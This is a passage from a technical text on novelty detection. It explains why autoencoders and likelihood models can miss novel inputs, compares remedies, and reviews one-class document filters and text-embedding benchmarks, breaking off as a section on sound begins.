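No threshold can catch a novel input that scores lower than the normal ones. Premise 2 of the argument, that error is high on novel inputs, requires such low-scoring inputs to be rare, but nothing in training ensures this. In *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection Are Unreliable*, Bouman and Heskes (2025) prove that a linear autoencoder can reproduce inputs perfectly at any distance from the normal data. They then look for the same failure in nonlinear networks.

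### Zero error at any distance

If the data have a mean of zero, the best linear autoencoder with a p-number code projects each input onto the first p principal components. These components are the columns of a matrix V. They have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, so VᵀV = I and the output for an input x is VVᵀx.

1. Choose any list c of p numbers and let a = Vc, an input made up entirely of the kept components.
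2. The output for a is VVᵀVc. Because VᵀV = I, this equals Vc, which is a itself, so the error is zero.
3. Increasing c moves a farther out. The training examples occupy a limited region, so a large enough c puts a farther than any chosen distance from all of them.

Adding biases changes nothing, because the best biases only subtract the mean and add it back.

In the example of two sensors that always agree, the normal readings lie on a short diagonal from (−1, −1) to (1, 1). The input (100, 100) has the code 100 and the output (100, 100), so its error is zero, although the nearest normal reading is 140 away. If each sensor has noise with a variance of 0.01, the average squared error on normal readings is 0.01, so (100, 100) looks more normal than a typical normal reading. Imperfect training data might tilt the fitted line by a tenth of a degree. The squared error at (100, 100) would then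 be 0.06, but a nearby input, (100.2, 99.8), would have an error of zero.

### Extrapolation and interpolation

Most modern networks use ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. For the two sensors, the code z = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + 2) and the output ((z − 2)/2, (z − 2)/2) reproduce every normal reading. They also reproduce (100, 100), because the unit stays on, so the network fails to detect that reading as novel. At (−100, −100) the unit switches off and the output is (−1, −1), giving a squared error of 19,602, so the network can detect that reading.

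A larger ReLU network also becomes linear far from the data, where no more units switch on or off. Bouman and Heskes trained small autoencoders to compress synthetic two-dimensional points into one number, and counted a mean squared error below 0.1 as near-perfect. With a single Gaussian cluster, the ReLU network had a near-perfect region well outside the data, where the error was lower than in much of the area the data occupied. With noisy points along the curve x₂ = x₁², the near-perfect regions were larger. The encoder and decoder did not always match exactly in regions far from the data, so the low error need not continue indefinitely as it does in the linear case.

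A sigmoid network trained on the single cluster did not extrapolate in this way. Its output was a weighted sum of five units, each between 0 and 1, so it could not keep growing with the input. However, sigmoids make deep networks harder to train because of vanishing gradients.

Both kinds of network interpolated between two clusters, so they reconstructed some points in the gap well. The ReLU network had a low-error area there, which Bouman and Heskes attribute to units whose weights had barely changed from their starting values. The sigmoid network had a low-error strip across the gap, where the units for one cluster overlapped with those for the other. No point on the strip had a lower error than every normal point, but many had a lower error than a large share of them. Even an ideal denoiser has a similar low-error region midway between two groups.

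#### Decoded images of digits

Bouman and Heskes also trained an autoencoder with a two-number code on MNIST's 4s, 5s and 7s. They decoded a grid of codes into images, passed each image back through the network and measured the reconstruction error. One code outside the normal region produced an image that resembled no digit but had an error of only 0.014, while the lowest error on any training image was 8.47. When they trained on 0s and 1s instead, a code between the two groups produced a blend of the digits with an error of 0.022, compared with at least 1.61 for the training images.

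These comparisons make the problem look worse than it may be in practice. The decoder had produced the test images, so the network could match them almost exactly, unlike real handwriting. The experiment shows that the network can output images that are not digits, but it does not show that a real novel image would resemble one of them. Some extrapolation was also desirable, since one low-error region contained slanted 1s, which are unusual but normal.

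The failures also depended on the choice of digits and on the random starting weights. Some low-error regions disappeared after one pass through the training data and came back after the next. Someone with only normal data cannot tell whether a particular network has such a region where novel inputs would fall.

### Ranges that are too broad or too narrow

A network's range is the set of all outputs it can produce. Yamaç, Mustu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Unsupervised Learning Succeed or Fail?*, a preprint from September, explain both extrapolation and interpolation as the result of a range that is too broad. They compare three possible ranges for normal data that fall into groups:

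- the union, which contains the groups and nothing else
- the join, which also contains every sum of points from different groups
- the meet, which contains only what all the groups share

Suppose one group lies along the first axis of a three-dimensional space and another along the second. Their union is the two axes, their join is the plane through them, and their meet is the origin. The table gives the distance from each of three inputs to each range.

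| Range | (0, 4, 0), normal | (3, 4, 0), novel | (0, 0, 2), novel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Join | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Union | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Meet | 4 | 5 | 2 |

Only the union separates the normal input from both novel ones. A linear autoencoder cannot have the union as its range, because if it reproduces both axes, it must also reproduce every sum of points on them. In a test on synthetic data of this kind, a linear network with a two-number code had an AUROC of 0.46, while a ReLU network with the same code width had an AUROC of 1. A linear network with a one-number code had high errors on both normal and novel inputs, and its AUROC was 0.42.

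When the code is too narrow, it tends to keep what the groups have in common. Suppose M equally common groups all vary along a shared direction with variance v, and each also varies along its own direction with variance w. The variance along each group's own direction is only w/M across the whole dataset, so a linear autoencoder keeps the shared direction first whenever v > w/M. With ten groups, it keeps a shared direction with variance 1 before an individual direction with variance 9. The network then discards what distinguishes each group, and normal inputs can raise false alarms even without a domain shift.

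The distances in the table are the lowest possible errors for each range. A real network can have a higher error, because its output isn't always the point in its range nearest to the input.

#### Why a 1 can pass as normal

Yamaç and colleagues repeated the test with the digits 4, 5 and 7 as the normal data and real images of the other seven digits as the novel inputs. Widening the code from two numbers to nine raised the AUROC from 0.866 to 0.893, which suggests that the original code was too narrow to represent all the normal variation.

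A second autoencoder, trained to preserve normal codes and reject perturbed ones, then processed the code. The two scores for each image were the error in the final image and the change that the second autoencoder made to the code. Together, the thresholds for these scores gave false alarms on about 5% of normal images.

| Novel digit | Caught by image error | Caught by change in code | Missed by both |
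|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.2% | 32.5% | 4.2% |
| 1 | 12.3% | 57.6% | 39.6% |
| 2 | 96.5% | 44.4% | 2.4% |
| 3 | 82.7% | 12.9% | 16.5% |
| 6 | 58.1% | 38.8% | 36.4% |
| 8 | 87.6% | 12.4% | 11.7% |
| 9 | 10.1% | 4.9% | 87.0% |

A 1 is little more than the upright stroke of a 4 or a 7, so a network that can draw those digits probably needs little extra freedom to draw a 1. In the terms of Yamaç and colleagues, the 1 lies in the join but outside the union. The first autoencoder therefore reproduced it, and the second often changed it into something like a 7. By contrast, the first autoencoder had already turned an 8 into something like a 5, so the image error was large and the second autoencoder had little left to change.

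The low error on 9s is harder to fix. Yamaç and colleagues say that 9s are close to the normal digits in pixel-by-pixel distance, as many differ from a 4 by only a short stroke. Even a network that could output all the normal digits and nothing else would then reconstruct 9s with low error.

### High likelihood for unfamiliar images

A density model might seem to avoid the problem. Its total probability must be 1, so it cannot give high density to large regions outside the normal data. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, tested this on images. Their main model, Glow, is a normalizing flow, an invertible network that maps each input x to a point z of the same size. Normal inputs should map to a standard Gaussian distribution, and the density of x is then

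log p(x) = log p(z) + log |det ∂z/∂x|

where the last term corrects for how much the network stretches the space around x.

The table gives each average score in bits per dimension, which is −log₂ p(x) divided by the number of values in the image. A lower score means a higher likelihood.

| Training data | Training images | New images of the same kind | Unfamiliar images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 2.90 | 2.96 | 1.83 (MNIST digits) |
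| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 3.39 | 3.46 | 2.39 (SVHN house numbers) |

The unfamiliar images had the higher likelihood in both cases. Two other kinds of density model behaved the same way, and averaging five Glow models did not help. The effect was asymmetric, because a model trained on house numbers did not assign a higher likelihood to photographs. Images of a single colour had the highest likelihood of all.

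Nalisnick and colleagues point out that the house numbers have roughly the same average pixel values as the photographs but vary less. Suppose that normal inputs consist of 3,072 independent values with mean 0 and variance 1, drawn from N(0, 1), and that novel inputs consist of as many values from N(0, 0.5), which has variance 0.5. Even under the exact density of the normal data, the log density of novel inputs is on average 768 higher than that of normal inputs. The density is highest at the input whose values are all zero, although nearly every normal input lies at a distance of about 55 from it.

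A follow-up paper, *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019), therefore tested whether the likelihood was typical of normal data, not just whether it was high. This test detected several of the difficult image collections. In the Gaussian example, it would easily detect the novel inputs, because their likelihoods are about 20 standard deviations above the normal average. It cannot distinguish normal and novel inputs that have similar likelihoods.

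Later researchers disagreed about the cause. According to *The Signal in the Noise* (2026), some blame errors in the learned density, and others say that low-level features common to many image collections dominate the likelihood. Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024), in *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox*, explain how a model can give an image high density but almost never generate anything like it. In their example, probability concentrates near a flat sheet and, far away, near a thin line. If the sheet is 0.0001 thick and the line holds only 0.1% of the probability, the density at the centre of the line is still about ten times that of the sheet. Their detector accepts an input only if its likelihood is high and the model's density spreads out in enough directions around it. They report that it matches or beats the best methods using the same models.

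These explanations are partly compatible. The Gaussian example shows that ranking inputs by density can put them in the wrong order even when the density is exact. But the true density of CIFAR-10 photographs should be almost zero at an image of a house number, so a model that assigns such an image a high density has also learned the density incorrectly.

The problem seems less common outside images. Kim, Phee and Yoon (2026), in *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?*, tested a normalizing flow on 47 datasets of tabular measurements. Its average AUROC was 0.858, while the best of the 13 other detectors averaged 0.836. For comparison, they cite an AUROC of 0.064 for Glow with CIFAR-10 as normal and SVHN as novel. They attribute the difference to tables having fewer dimensions and weaker correlations. Their result is probably optimistic,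 because they chose each detector's settings to maximise its average AUROC over the same datasets. They also count a failure only when most other detectors do clearly better, so they did not count a dataset on which the flow scored below chance.

Simple images can also have low reconstruction error, even when they are novel. Yamaç and colleagues tested a pretrained variational autoencoder, a probabilistic kind of autoencoder, on sharp and blurred video frames. It reconstructed the blurred frames more accurately because they contained less fine detail. When the most strongly blurred frames were treated as novel, the AUROC was 0.035, which means a blurred frame almost always scored as more normal than a sharp one.

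### Four remedies

**Memory of normal prototypes.** Gong and colleagues' 2019 memory autoencoder stores prototype codes learned from normal data. It replaces each input's code with a weighted average of these prototypes before decoding. In the two-sensor example, prototypes between −1 and 1 would limit the output to that part of the normal diagonal, so (100, 100) would have an error of at least 19,602. But an average of prototypes from two different groups could still fall between the groups.

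Bouman and Heskes say that the memory can limit extrapolation but complicates training and severely reduces the network's ability to reconstruct inputs. The network with memory performed poorly in comparisons by Yamaç and colleagues. With one CIFAR-10 class as normal, its average AUROC was 0.585, against 0.690 for a plain autoencoder. On heart-arrhythmia records, its F-measure was 0.51 against 0.61. Other differences between the networks may explain part of both gaps.

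Denouden and colleagues (2018) added the Mahalanobis distance between an input's code and the normal codes to the reconstruction error. For the two sensors, the normal codes have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1/3, so the code 100 has a squared distance of 30,000. The Mahalanobis distance can also detect inputs that would pass a check on each sensor separately. For example, if a component with a standard deviation of 1 is spread evenly over 320 sensors, an input ten standard deviations from the mean along that component differs from the mean by only 0.56 on each sensor.

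Computing the distance takes little compute, but someone has to decide how much weight to give it relative to the reconstruction error. The distance also fails for inputs whose codes fall between groups of normal codes. If the normal codes cluster around −3 and 3, a code of 0 is at their mean and has the lowest possible distance. Bouman and Heskes did not test this remedy, but they doubt that distances in the code are always enough, because anomalies can have codes close to normal ones. The digit results give some support to the general idea of scoring the code, since 48% of the 1s were caught only by the change in their codes.

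**Normalised autoencoders.** Yoon and colleagues (2021) turned the reconstruction error E(x) into a density:

p(x) = exp(−E(x)/T) / Z

Here T is a constant and Z is the total of exp(−E(x)/T) over all possible inputs, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. To raise the density of normal data, the network must now both lower their error and raise the error on other inputs that it reproduces well, because those inputs add to Z. A linear autoencoder with unbounded inputs could not satisfy this definition, since its error is zero along an infinite line and Z would be infinite.

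This method addresses premise 2 most directly, because training acts on error outside the normal data. However, Z is too large a sum to compute, so training has to keep generating low-error inputs and raising their error, which is slow and can miss some regions. Bouman and Heskes cite the method as a way to constrain reconstruction but do not test it. Even a perfectly trained version would rank inputs by density, so it could still give simple images low scores, as in the Gaussian example.

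**Push-and-pull training.** Yamaç and colleagues perturb a normal example s to get s̃ and pass it through the network to get ŝ. With d as a distance, they add this loss to the ordinary reconstruction error:

d(ŝ, s) + max(0, α d(s̃, s) − d(ŝ, s̃))

The first term pulls the output towards the clean example, as in denoising. The second pushes the output away from the perturbed input until the distance between them is at least α times the size of the perturbation. If the network restores the clean example exactly, that distance equals the size of the perturbation, so the second term has no effect unless α is above 1. The best values of α in the tests were 2 and 3.

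The table compares average AUROCs with only the pull (α = 0) and with the push added. In every row except the first, each test treats a single class or group of classes as normal.

| Normal data | Plain autoencoder | Pull only | Push and pull |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 4, 5 and 7 | 0.893 | 0.895 | 0.897 |
| MNIST, one digit | 0.947 | 0.985 | 0.994 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.916 | 0.938 | 0.948 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.690 | 0.693 | 0.713 |
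| CIFAR-100 | 0.654 | 0.668 | 0.686 |

Much of the improvement on single MNIST digits and on clothing came from the pull, while most of the improvement on CIFAR-10 came from the push. With 4, 5 and 7 as normal, the differences are smaller than the variation between training runs. Adding the second autoencoder raised that result to 0.909, and also adding masking and a sparsity penalty raised it to 0.929. On CIFAR-100, even the two-stage version reached only 0.689, compared with about 0.79 for methods that learn to recognise image transformations.

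The gains were larger on degraded photographs. Across 16 tests with noise, blur, rain and underwater images, push-and-pull training raised the average AUROC from the plain autoencoder's 0.504 to 0.929. The plain autoencoder was easy to improve on because its code had 75% as many numbers as its input and it copied almost everything. Training included artificial blur and noise but no rain or underwater images, so the method generalised beyond the perturbations used in training. In the rain and underwater tests, though, the normal images came from a different, higher-resolution collection, which may have made the task easier.

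Push-and-pull training requires choosing suitable perturbations, and its guarantee covers only the kinds sampled in training. Each added stage also needs separate training. In the single-class benchmarks, the team used validation data containing anomalies to choose α and decide when to stop training, so those results do not show what the method would achieve with normal data alone.

### Where autoencoders still work

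Plain autoencoders often do well despite these failures. Yamaç and colleagues' plain network had an average AUROC of 0.947 with one MNIST digit as normal, and image error caught more than 95% of the 0s and 2s in the three-digit test. Bouman and Heskes proved that undetectable inputs exist, but not how often a real fault would produce one. Reconstruction error is informative, but it can fairly be called unreliable in the sense that good results on known anomalies do not guarantee good results on others.

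The method is most likely to work when normal data form one compact group and the novelty breaks a relationship that holds within that group. It is less reliable when normal data are varied. When seven digits were normal and only 1, 3 and 7 were novel, the plain network's AUROC fell to 0.704, although the hard-to-detect 1s also made up a larger share of the novel images in that test.

An engineer can look for some blind spots without real anomalies. Blurred, weakened or constant versions of normal inputs test whether the score is biased towards simple inputs, and a limit on the code catches extreme extrapolation. Bouman and Heskes also recommend searching for codes that decode to abnormal inputs with low error. Any input with zero error must be an output of the decoder, so in principle this search can find all such inputs. A grid is enough for a two-number code, but for the 20-number code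 of the Siemens motor monitor, ten values per number would give 10²⁰ combinations. For larger codes, Bouman and Heskes suggest following the gradient instead, which may find some blind spots but cannot show that there are none.

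## Novelty in documents

Someone who saves articles about a subject gives a program examples of what they want, but none of what they don't. Articles they never opened make poor negative examples because the person might still find them interesting later, as Kassab and Alexandre (2008) point out in *Incremental data-driven learning of a novelty detection model for one-class classification*. In the 2000s, Larry Manevitz and Malik Yousef worked on finding more documents on a topic from positive examples alone.

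In document filtering, the on-topic documents are the normal data. People use a document filter to find the normal items, unlike a motor monitor, which operators install to detect abnormal ones. When an autoencoder reconstructs an off-topic document well, the filter accepts it and the user gets an irrelevant article.

### How a document becomes a vector

The simplest way to turn a document into numbers is to count how often it contains each word in a fixed vocabulary. Common words such as "said" then get the highest counts, even though they reveal little about the topic. Tf-idf (term frequency–inverse document frequency) corrects for this by multiplying each count by log(N/d), where N is the number of documents in a collection and d is the number that contain the word. The table shows a document with three different words and a collection of 1,000 documents.

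| Word | Count | Documents containing it | log₁₀(N/d) | Weight | Weight scaled to length 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| said | 4 | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| oil | 3 | 100 | 1 | 3 | 0.6 |
| barrel | 2 | 10 | 2 | 4 | 0.8 |

The last column shows each weight divided by the length of the vector, √(3² + 4²) = 5, so that a long document doesn't get larger numbers than a short one on the same topic. The vector contains no information about word order.

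In the one-class setting, tf-idf can eliminate the most typical words. If the collection consists of 50 articles about oil and all of them contain "oil", the weight of that word is log(50/50) = 0. Using a general collection avoids this, but then the weights depend on off-topic documents, even if nobody has labelled them.

In *Document Representation for One-Class SVM*, Wu et al. (2004) blamed standard word weights for the poor results of one-class support vector machines (SVMs) on text. With modified weights, a one-class SVM trained on a small portion of the positive examples reached up to 95% of the performance of a two-class SVM trained on all the labelled data.

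### The bottleneck filter

In *Document classification on neural networks using only positive examples* (2000), Manevitz and Yousef used a bottleneck autoencoder with a single hidden layer as a filter that accepts documents with low reconstruction error. The network learns from on-topic documents which words tend to occur together. An article with "oil", "barrel" and "refinery" fits the pattern, while a recipe with olive oil contains "oil" without the words that usually accompany it.

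Researchers have tested document novelty filters on the Reuters collection, which *Single Class Universum-SVM* (2019) describes as 21,578 news stories from 1987 in 135 categories, mostly about business and the economy. They typically train a filter on the stories in one category and count stories from the others as novel.

In *One-Class SVMs for Document Classification*, Manevitz and Yousef (2001) compared the network with two one-class SVMs and with one-class versions of three older methods. Rocchio's method compares a document with a prototype of the topic, nearest neighbour compares it with the most similar training document, and naive Bayes combines the probabilities of its words. Neither SVM needs real off-topic documents. The standard SVM separates the training documents from the origin. The other also treats documents near the origin as negative examples, and Kassab and Alexandre explain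 that it finds them by counting how many of the topic's words each document contains.

The standard SVM beat every other method except the network. Its results were "essentially comparable" to the network's, though occasionally worse. Manevitz and Yousef still considered the network more robust, because the SVM results depended on the kernel and the word weights in ways they did not understand. *A One-Sided Classification Toolkit with Applications in the Analysis of Spectroscopy Data* (2018) notes that the SVM needs less computation.

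Manevitz and Yousef went further in *One-class document classification via Neural Networks* (2007), where the network seemed better than the one-class SVM as well. They also found that retrieval improved substantially when they first applied a "Hadamard" transformation to the word weights. The name refers to multiplying two lists entry by entry.

Kassab and Alexandre object that the 2001 comparison does not make clear how Manevitz and Yousef set the threshold for any method except the SVM. The comparison is therefore weak evidence for premise 4, that normal data are enough to set the threshold.

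Some later detectors explicitly train on documents from other topics. *Single Class Universum-SVM* added stories about foreign exchange to the training of a one-class SVM for crude oil, which improved the results at one setting. Adding stories about trade made no significant difference, so the benefit depends on which topic is added.

### ILoNDF and a less favourable test

Kassab and Alexandre developed a rival detector called ILoNDF (incremental data-driven learning of a novelty detector filter). It builds on Kohonen and Oja's 1976 filter, which removes the part of an input that a weighted sum of the training examples could reproduce and treats the rest as novel.

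The older filter learns too quickly. If the vocabulary has three words and the training documents are (1, 0, 0), (1, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 1), weighted sums of these can produce any vector, so the filter no longer finds anything novel. It treats the third word, which occurred once, as no less familiar than the first, which occurred in every document.

ILoNDF starts with a matrix Φ of zeros and updates it for each training document x:

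v = (I + Φ)x

Φ ← I + Φ − vvᵀ/‖v‖²

After n documents, the novelty of an input x is ‖Φx‖/(n‖x‖). Adding the identity matrix I at every step makes all words partly novel again, so a word becomes familiar only if it keeps recurring. Familiarity is 1 minus novelty, and the three words in the example have familiarities of 0.41, 0.30 and 0.20. The final score combines this measure with the document's similarity to a vector of familiar words.

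Kassab and Alexandre tested the detectors on the ten largest Reuters categories and on WebKB, a collection of university web pages in categories such as "student" and "course". They trained on one category at a time and chose the vocabulary only from that category's training documents. The next table shows how much the word weights affected the results on Reuters with the largest vocabulary, which contained the words found in at least 5% of a category's training documents. Results are given as mean average precision, roughly the area under the precision-recall curve, with on-topic documents as positive. A random ranking would score about 0.1.

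| Weight of each word present | Autoencoder | One-class SVM | ILoNDF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count, scaled to length 1 | 0.450 | 0.515 | 0.538 |
| Logarithm of count, scaled to length 1 | 0.627 | 0.620 | 0.676 |
| Between 0.5 and 1, not scaled | 0.137 | 0.636 | 0.696 |
| Always 1, not scaled | 0.115 | 0.428 | 0.660 |

Manevitz and Yousef had preferred the network for its robustness, but here it was by far the most sensitive of the three, doing little better than chance with unscaled weights.

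A likely reason is that reconstruction error depends on the size of the vector. Suppose four words are typical of a topic and a linear autoencoder keeps only the direction in which all four rise together. With unscaled weights, an on-topic document containing two of the words, (1, 1, 0, 0), has a squared error of 1. An off-topic document containing only one, (1, 0, 0, 0), has an error of 0.75, so it looks more relevant. Scaling both vectors to length 1 changes the first error to 0.5 and leaves the second at 0.75, which ranks them correctly. A linear SVM avoids the problem because it adds up the weights of the typical words, so a document with few of them gets a low total and counts as off topic.

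Scaling did not always help. On WebKB with a vocabulary of ten words, the network did best with unscaled weights of 1. Scaling also cannot help with a document that contains none of the vocabulary words, because its vector is all zeros and this autoencoder reproduces it perfectly.

The number of hidden units mattered much less. As it increased from 10% to 75% of the number of inputs, the network's average precision on Reuters stayed between 0.59 and 0.64.

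#### After setting a threshold

The table below compares the detectors at their best word weights, again with the largest vocabulary. The F-measures are averages over the categories, with thresholds set by each method's own rule.

| Detector | Reuters, average precision | Reuters, F-measure | WebKB, average precision | WebKB, F-measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 0.627 | 0.542 | 0.430 | 0.375 |
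| One-class SVM | 0.636 | 0.590 | 0.504 | 0.409 |
| ILoNDF | 0.696 | 0.590 | 0.512 | 0.382 |

ILoNDF ranks documents best on both collections, but it loses most of its advantage when it has to classify the documents with a threshold. It then ties with the SVM on Reuters and does worse on WebKB. Loosening the threshold by 5% raises its F-measure to 0.629 on Reuters but lowers it to 0.368 on WebKB.

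For the autoencoder, Kassab and Alexandre first tried a rule from Japkowicz and colleagues that adds a margin, such as 25%, to the highest training error. This let in too many irrelevant documents, so they switched to the average training error over the early rounds of training. On Reuters, the new rule gave a precision of 0.74 but a recall of only 0.43, meaning the filter rejected more than half of the relevant stories.

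The comparison is also not entirely one-class, because Kassab and Alexandre used labelled off-topic documents to find the SVM's ν, the share of training documents it may exclude, that gave the best average precision. They also chose the word weights based on their results. ILoNDF has no comparable setting to tune, so its good ranking is more credible than the SVM's, but it still requires a choice of word weights.

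### Sentence embeddings

Word counts don't capture that "crude" is closer in meaning to "petroleum" than to "violin". An embedding is a list of numbers that a trained model assigns to a word, sentence or document, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. An autoencoder can reconstruct an embedding just as it can reconstruct a list of word weights.

*Neural sentence embedding using only in-domain sentences for out-of-domain sentence detection* (Ryu, Kim and colleagues, 2018) uses one-class novelty detection to detect requests that a dialogue system cannot handle. For example, an assistant that manages schedules and messages should detect a request to recommend an Italian restaurant.

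In this system, an LSTM first learns to assign each supported request to its domain, such as weather or car navigation. Its final internal states serve as a sentence embedding of 300 numbers. An autoencoder then learns to compress the embeddings of supported requests to 150 numbers and reconstruct them. A large reconstruction error suggests that a request is unsupported. Training requires domain labels for the supported requests but no examples of unsupported ones.

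Ryu and colleagues had 5,755 Korean sentences from eight supported domains and 2,200 from five others, including finance and small talk. They trained on 80% of the supported sentences and tested on everything else. The table gives equal error rates for some of their combinations. The equal error rate is the share of supported requests that the system rejects when its threshold is set so that it accepts the same share of unsupported ones.

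| Sentence representation | Nearest neighbour | One-class SVM | Autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tf-idf | 27.6% | 33.8% | 14.0% |
| Average of pretrained word embeddings | 27.1% | 28.8% | 34.2% |
| LSTM trained to recognise speech acts | 25.9% | 20.4% | 11.0% |
| LSTM trained to recognise domains | 20.3% | 14.1% | 7.0% |

The autoencoder was the best detector with three of the four representations and the worst with the fourth. Its error rate varied by a factor of almost five depending on the representation. With the best representation, the choice of detector changed the error rate by a factor of three.

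Speech acts are categories such as question, statement and request. An LSTM trained to recognise them needs to preserve less information about the topic than one trained to recognise domains, which probably explains why its embeddings worked less well.

Adding domains had opposite effects on the autoencoder and the embedding. The average error rate rose as the number of supported domains increased from two to seven, as one would expect if the autoencoder had to reproduce more varied data. But results improved when the team trained the embedding on all eight domains and the autoencoder on only a subset.

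The best error rate of 7% is probably optimistic, because finding the point where the two error rates meet requires unsupported sentences, and Ryu and colleagues reported results only for the best training method and layer size for each combination.

### Context Vector Data Description

In *Self-Attentive, Multi-Context One-Class Classification for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection on Text*, Ruff, Zemlyanskiy and colleagues (2019) introduced Context Vector Data Description (CVDD), a method without a decoder. CVDD starts from pretrained embeddings of 300 numbers per word and learns several themes, or contexts, that recur in normal text.

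1. For each context k, a small network gives every word a weight. The weights are positive and add up to 1.
2. The weighted average of the word embeddings gives a vector m_k, which summarises the text from the point of view of that context.
3. The method compares m_k with a learned context vector c_k, using the distance ½(1 − cos(c_k, m_k)), where cos is the cosine of the angle between them.
4. The novelty score is the average of these distances over all the contexts.

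Training brings the summaries of normal texts close to the context vectors, while a penalty keeps the context vectors nearly perpendicular so that they cover different themes. CVDD is less prone to collapse than Deep SVDD, which can learn to give every input the same code. CVDD can only average the fixed embeddings of words in the text, so its summaries could become constant only if some word occurred in the same place in every training text, as could happen if a standard header were left in.

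Ruff and colleagues compared CVDD with a one-class SVM applied to the average of each document's word embeddings. They tested seven Reuters categories and six broad subjects from 20 Newsgroups, a collection of online discussion posts, treating each in turn as the normal class. The following results are their AUROCs for one set of word embeddings, GloVe, averaged over the classes.

| Detector | Reuters | 20 Newsgroups |
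|---|---|---|
| SVM, plain average | 0.933 | 0.714 |
| SVM, average weighted by tf-idf | 0.886 | 0.731 |
| CVDD, 3 contexts | 0.921 | 0.655 |
| CVDD, 10 contexts | 0.934 | 0.628 |

CVDD matches the simpler SVM on Reuters and does clearly worse on the discussion posts. The comparison somewhat favours the SVM, because Ruff and colleagues reported its best result from four settings of ν but averaged CVDD's results over its settings. Even so, CVDD's added complexity does not seem to improve detection. Its main benefit is that users can see which words received the most weight in each context.

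Ruff and colleagues also tried embeddings from BERT, an early language model that takes a word's context into account, but saw no improvement large enough to justify the computation.

### The embedding matters more than the detector

Benchmarks from the past two years have extended these comparisons to large language models. *Text-ADBench* (Xiao and Fan, 2025, revised August 2026) compared 33 embeddings per dataset. These came from older word embeddings, BERT and large models such as LLaMA-3, with several ways of combining the vectors for words or word fragments into one vector for the whole text. The study applied both simple and deep detectors to these embeddings.

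They found that detection depended largely on the quality of the embedding. With embeddings from large language models, deep detectors, which include autoencoders, had no advantage over simple ones such as the one-class SVM or the distance to the k-th nearest normal document. This fits the older results. Changing the word weights raised the average precision of Kassab and Alexandre's autoencoder from 0.115 to 0.627, while the best versions of the three detectors differed by only 0.07.

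A detector cannot recover information that the embedding has discarded. "The refinery bought the shipping company" and "The shipping company bought the refinery" have identical tf-idf vectors, so every detector gives them the same score. If an embedding places each topic in its own compact region, the distance to known documents is usually enough to detect novelty, and training a network to reconstruct the embeddings adds little.

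The choice of detector still matters to some extent. *TAD-Bench* (2025) cites an earlier benchmark, NLP-ADBench, in which no single method did best on every dataset. Xiao and Fan found that the results of different combinations follow a few common patterns, so a user could test some combinations and predict the results of the rest. Those tests would need labelled novel documents.

Using a pretrained embedding also weakens the claim that the detector learns from normal examples alone. The detector is trained only on normal documents, but the language model was trained on a vast amount of other text, probably including text much like the novel documents. This helps in practice, but it means that good results on news topics do not show how well a detector would handle a subject that is also missing from the language model's training text.

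For a new application, it makes sense to start with a good pretrained embedding and nearest-neighbour distance. An autoencoder is worth training only if it beats that combination.

### Three hard cases

Most of these tests, like the digit benchmarks, count everything from another category as novel, so they cannot show whether the detected novelties are the ones that matter (premise 3). Deciding what counts as novel is harder when only some aspects of a document are new.

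A linear autoencoder can miss a story on a new topic if the story uses familiar words. Suppose the normal stories are about either oil prices or shipping, and a tanker then spills its cargo. The story about the spill combines words from both groups. If oil-price stories have the vector (1, 0) and shipping stories have (0, 1), the spill story might have (0.71, 0.71). A linear autoencoder that reproduces both groups also reproduces this mixture with zero error. The nearest normal story is 0.77 away, so nearest-neighbour distance can detect the new story.

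Real topics overlap much more than in this example. Kassab and Alexandre report a 70.5% overlap in vocabulary between the Reuters categories for shipping and crude oil. An analyst watching for unexpected events would want an alarm for the spill, but someone using a filter to follow oil and shipping news would want to receive the story, so a low score would be right for them.

A document can cover a familiar topic in a new style. For example, a blogger might report a change in oil prices with slang that never appears in a news agency's stories. Tf-idf would give the post a very different vector from those stories, while a good embedding of meaning would place it near them. Someone collecting articles on oil would want the filter to accept the post.

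A moderator may instead want an embedding that captures style. Xiao and Fan give the example of an abusive comment among film reviews. The comment could be about the same film as the reviews around it, so an embedding that ignored style would make it harder to find. *TAD-Bench* cites a finding that anomalies of meaning and style are both easier to detect than those that depend only partly on the text. A false news story written like a true one is presumably in the harder group, since detecting it would require facts from outside the text.

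CVDD offers a partial solution, because a user can score a text on one context and ignore the others. On the recreation posts in 20 Newsgroups, with fastText word embeddings, the average over three contexts had an AUROC of 0.606, while the best single context had 0.851. Ruff and colleagues used the test labels to pick that context, so 0.851 is what a perfect choice could achieve. A real user would have to pick a context based on the lists of typical words.

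A document longer than any in training can have a high reconstruction error just because of its length. For example, duplicating a document's text doubles its raw word counts, which quadruples the squared error of a linear autoencoder without biases. Few users would want an alarm for length alone, and scaling the word-count vector to length 1 removes this effect.

Scaling and averaging can also hide a novel passage in a long document. Suppose that normal sentences have the embedding (1, 0) and abusive ones have (0, 1). A message with one sentence of each kind averages (0.5, 0.5), a distance of 0.71 from the normal embedding. A report with 98 normal sentences and two abusive ones averages (0.98, 0.02), a distance of 0.03, although it contains twice as many abusive sentences as the message.

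The detector can instead score each passage separately and use the highest score. But if each passage has a 1% chance of a false alarm, a document with 100 independent passages has a 63% chance of at least one. The engineer would need to set the threshold using the highest score from each normal document of similar length, and would have no such documents if the new one is much longer than all the normal ones.

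Ruff and colleagues' test on film reviews shows how easily one can misread such an alarm. They trained CVDD on 25,000 reviews, and the most anomalous of another 25,000 repeated the same phrase many times. A moderator would probably want to see that review. However, CVDD scores a text using weighted averages of its word embeddings, and repeating the entire text does not change those averages. If the review contained only that phrase, CVDD would have given it the same score had the phrase appeared once, so the words caused the alarm, not the repetition.

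## Novelty in sound

Like a detector for documents, a sound detector first needs a useful list of numbers to represent its input. Marchi and colleagues used household recordings with 16,000 samples a second per microphone. Their detector converts these samples into features.

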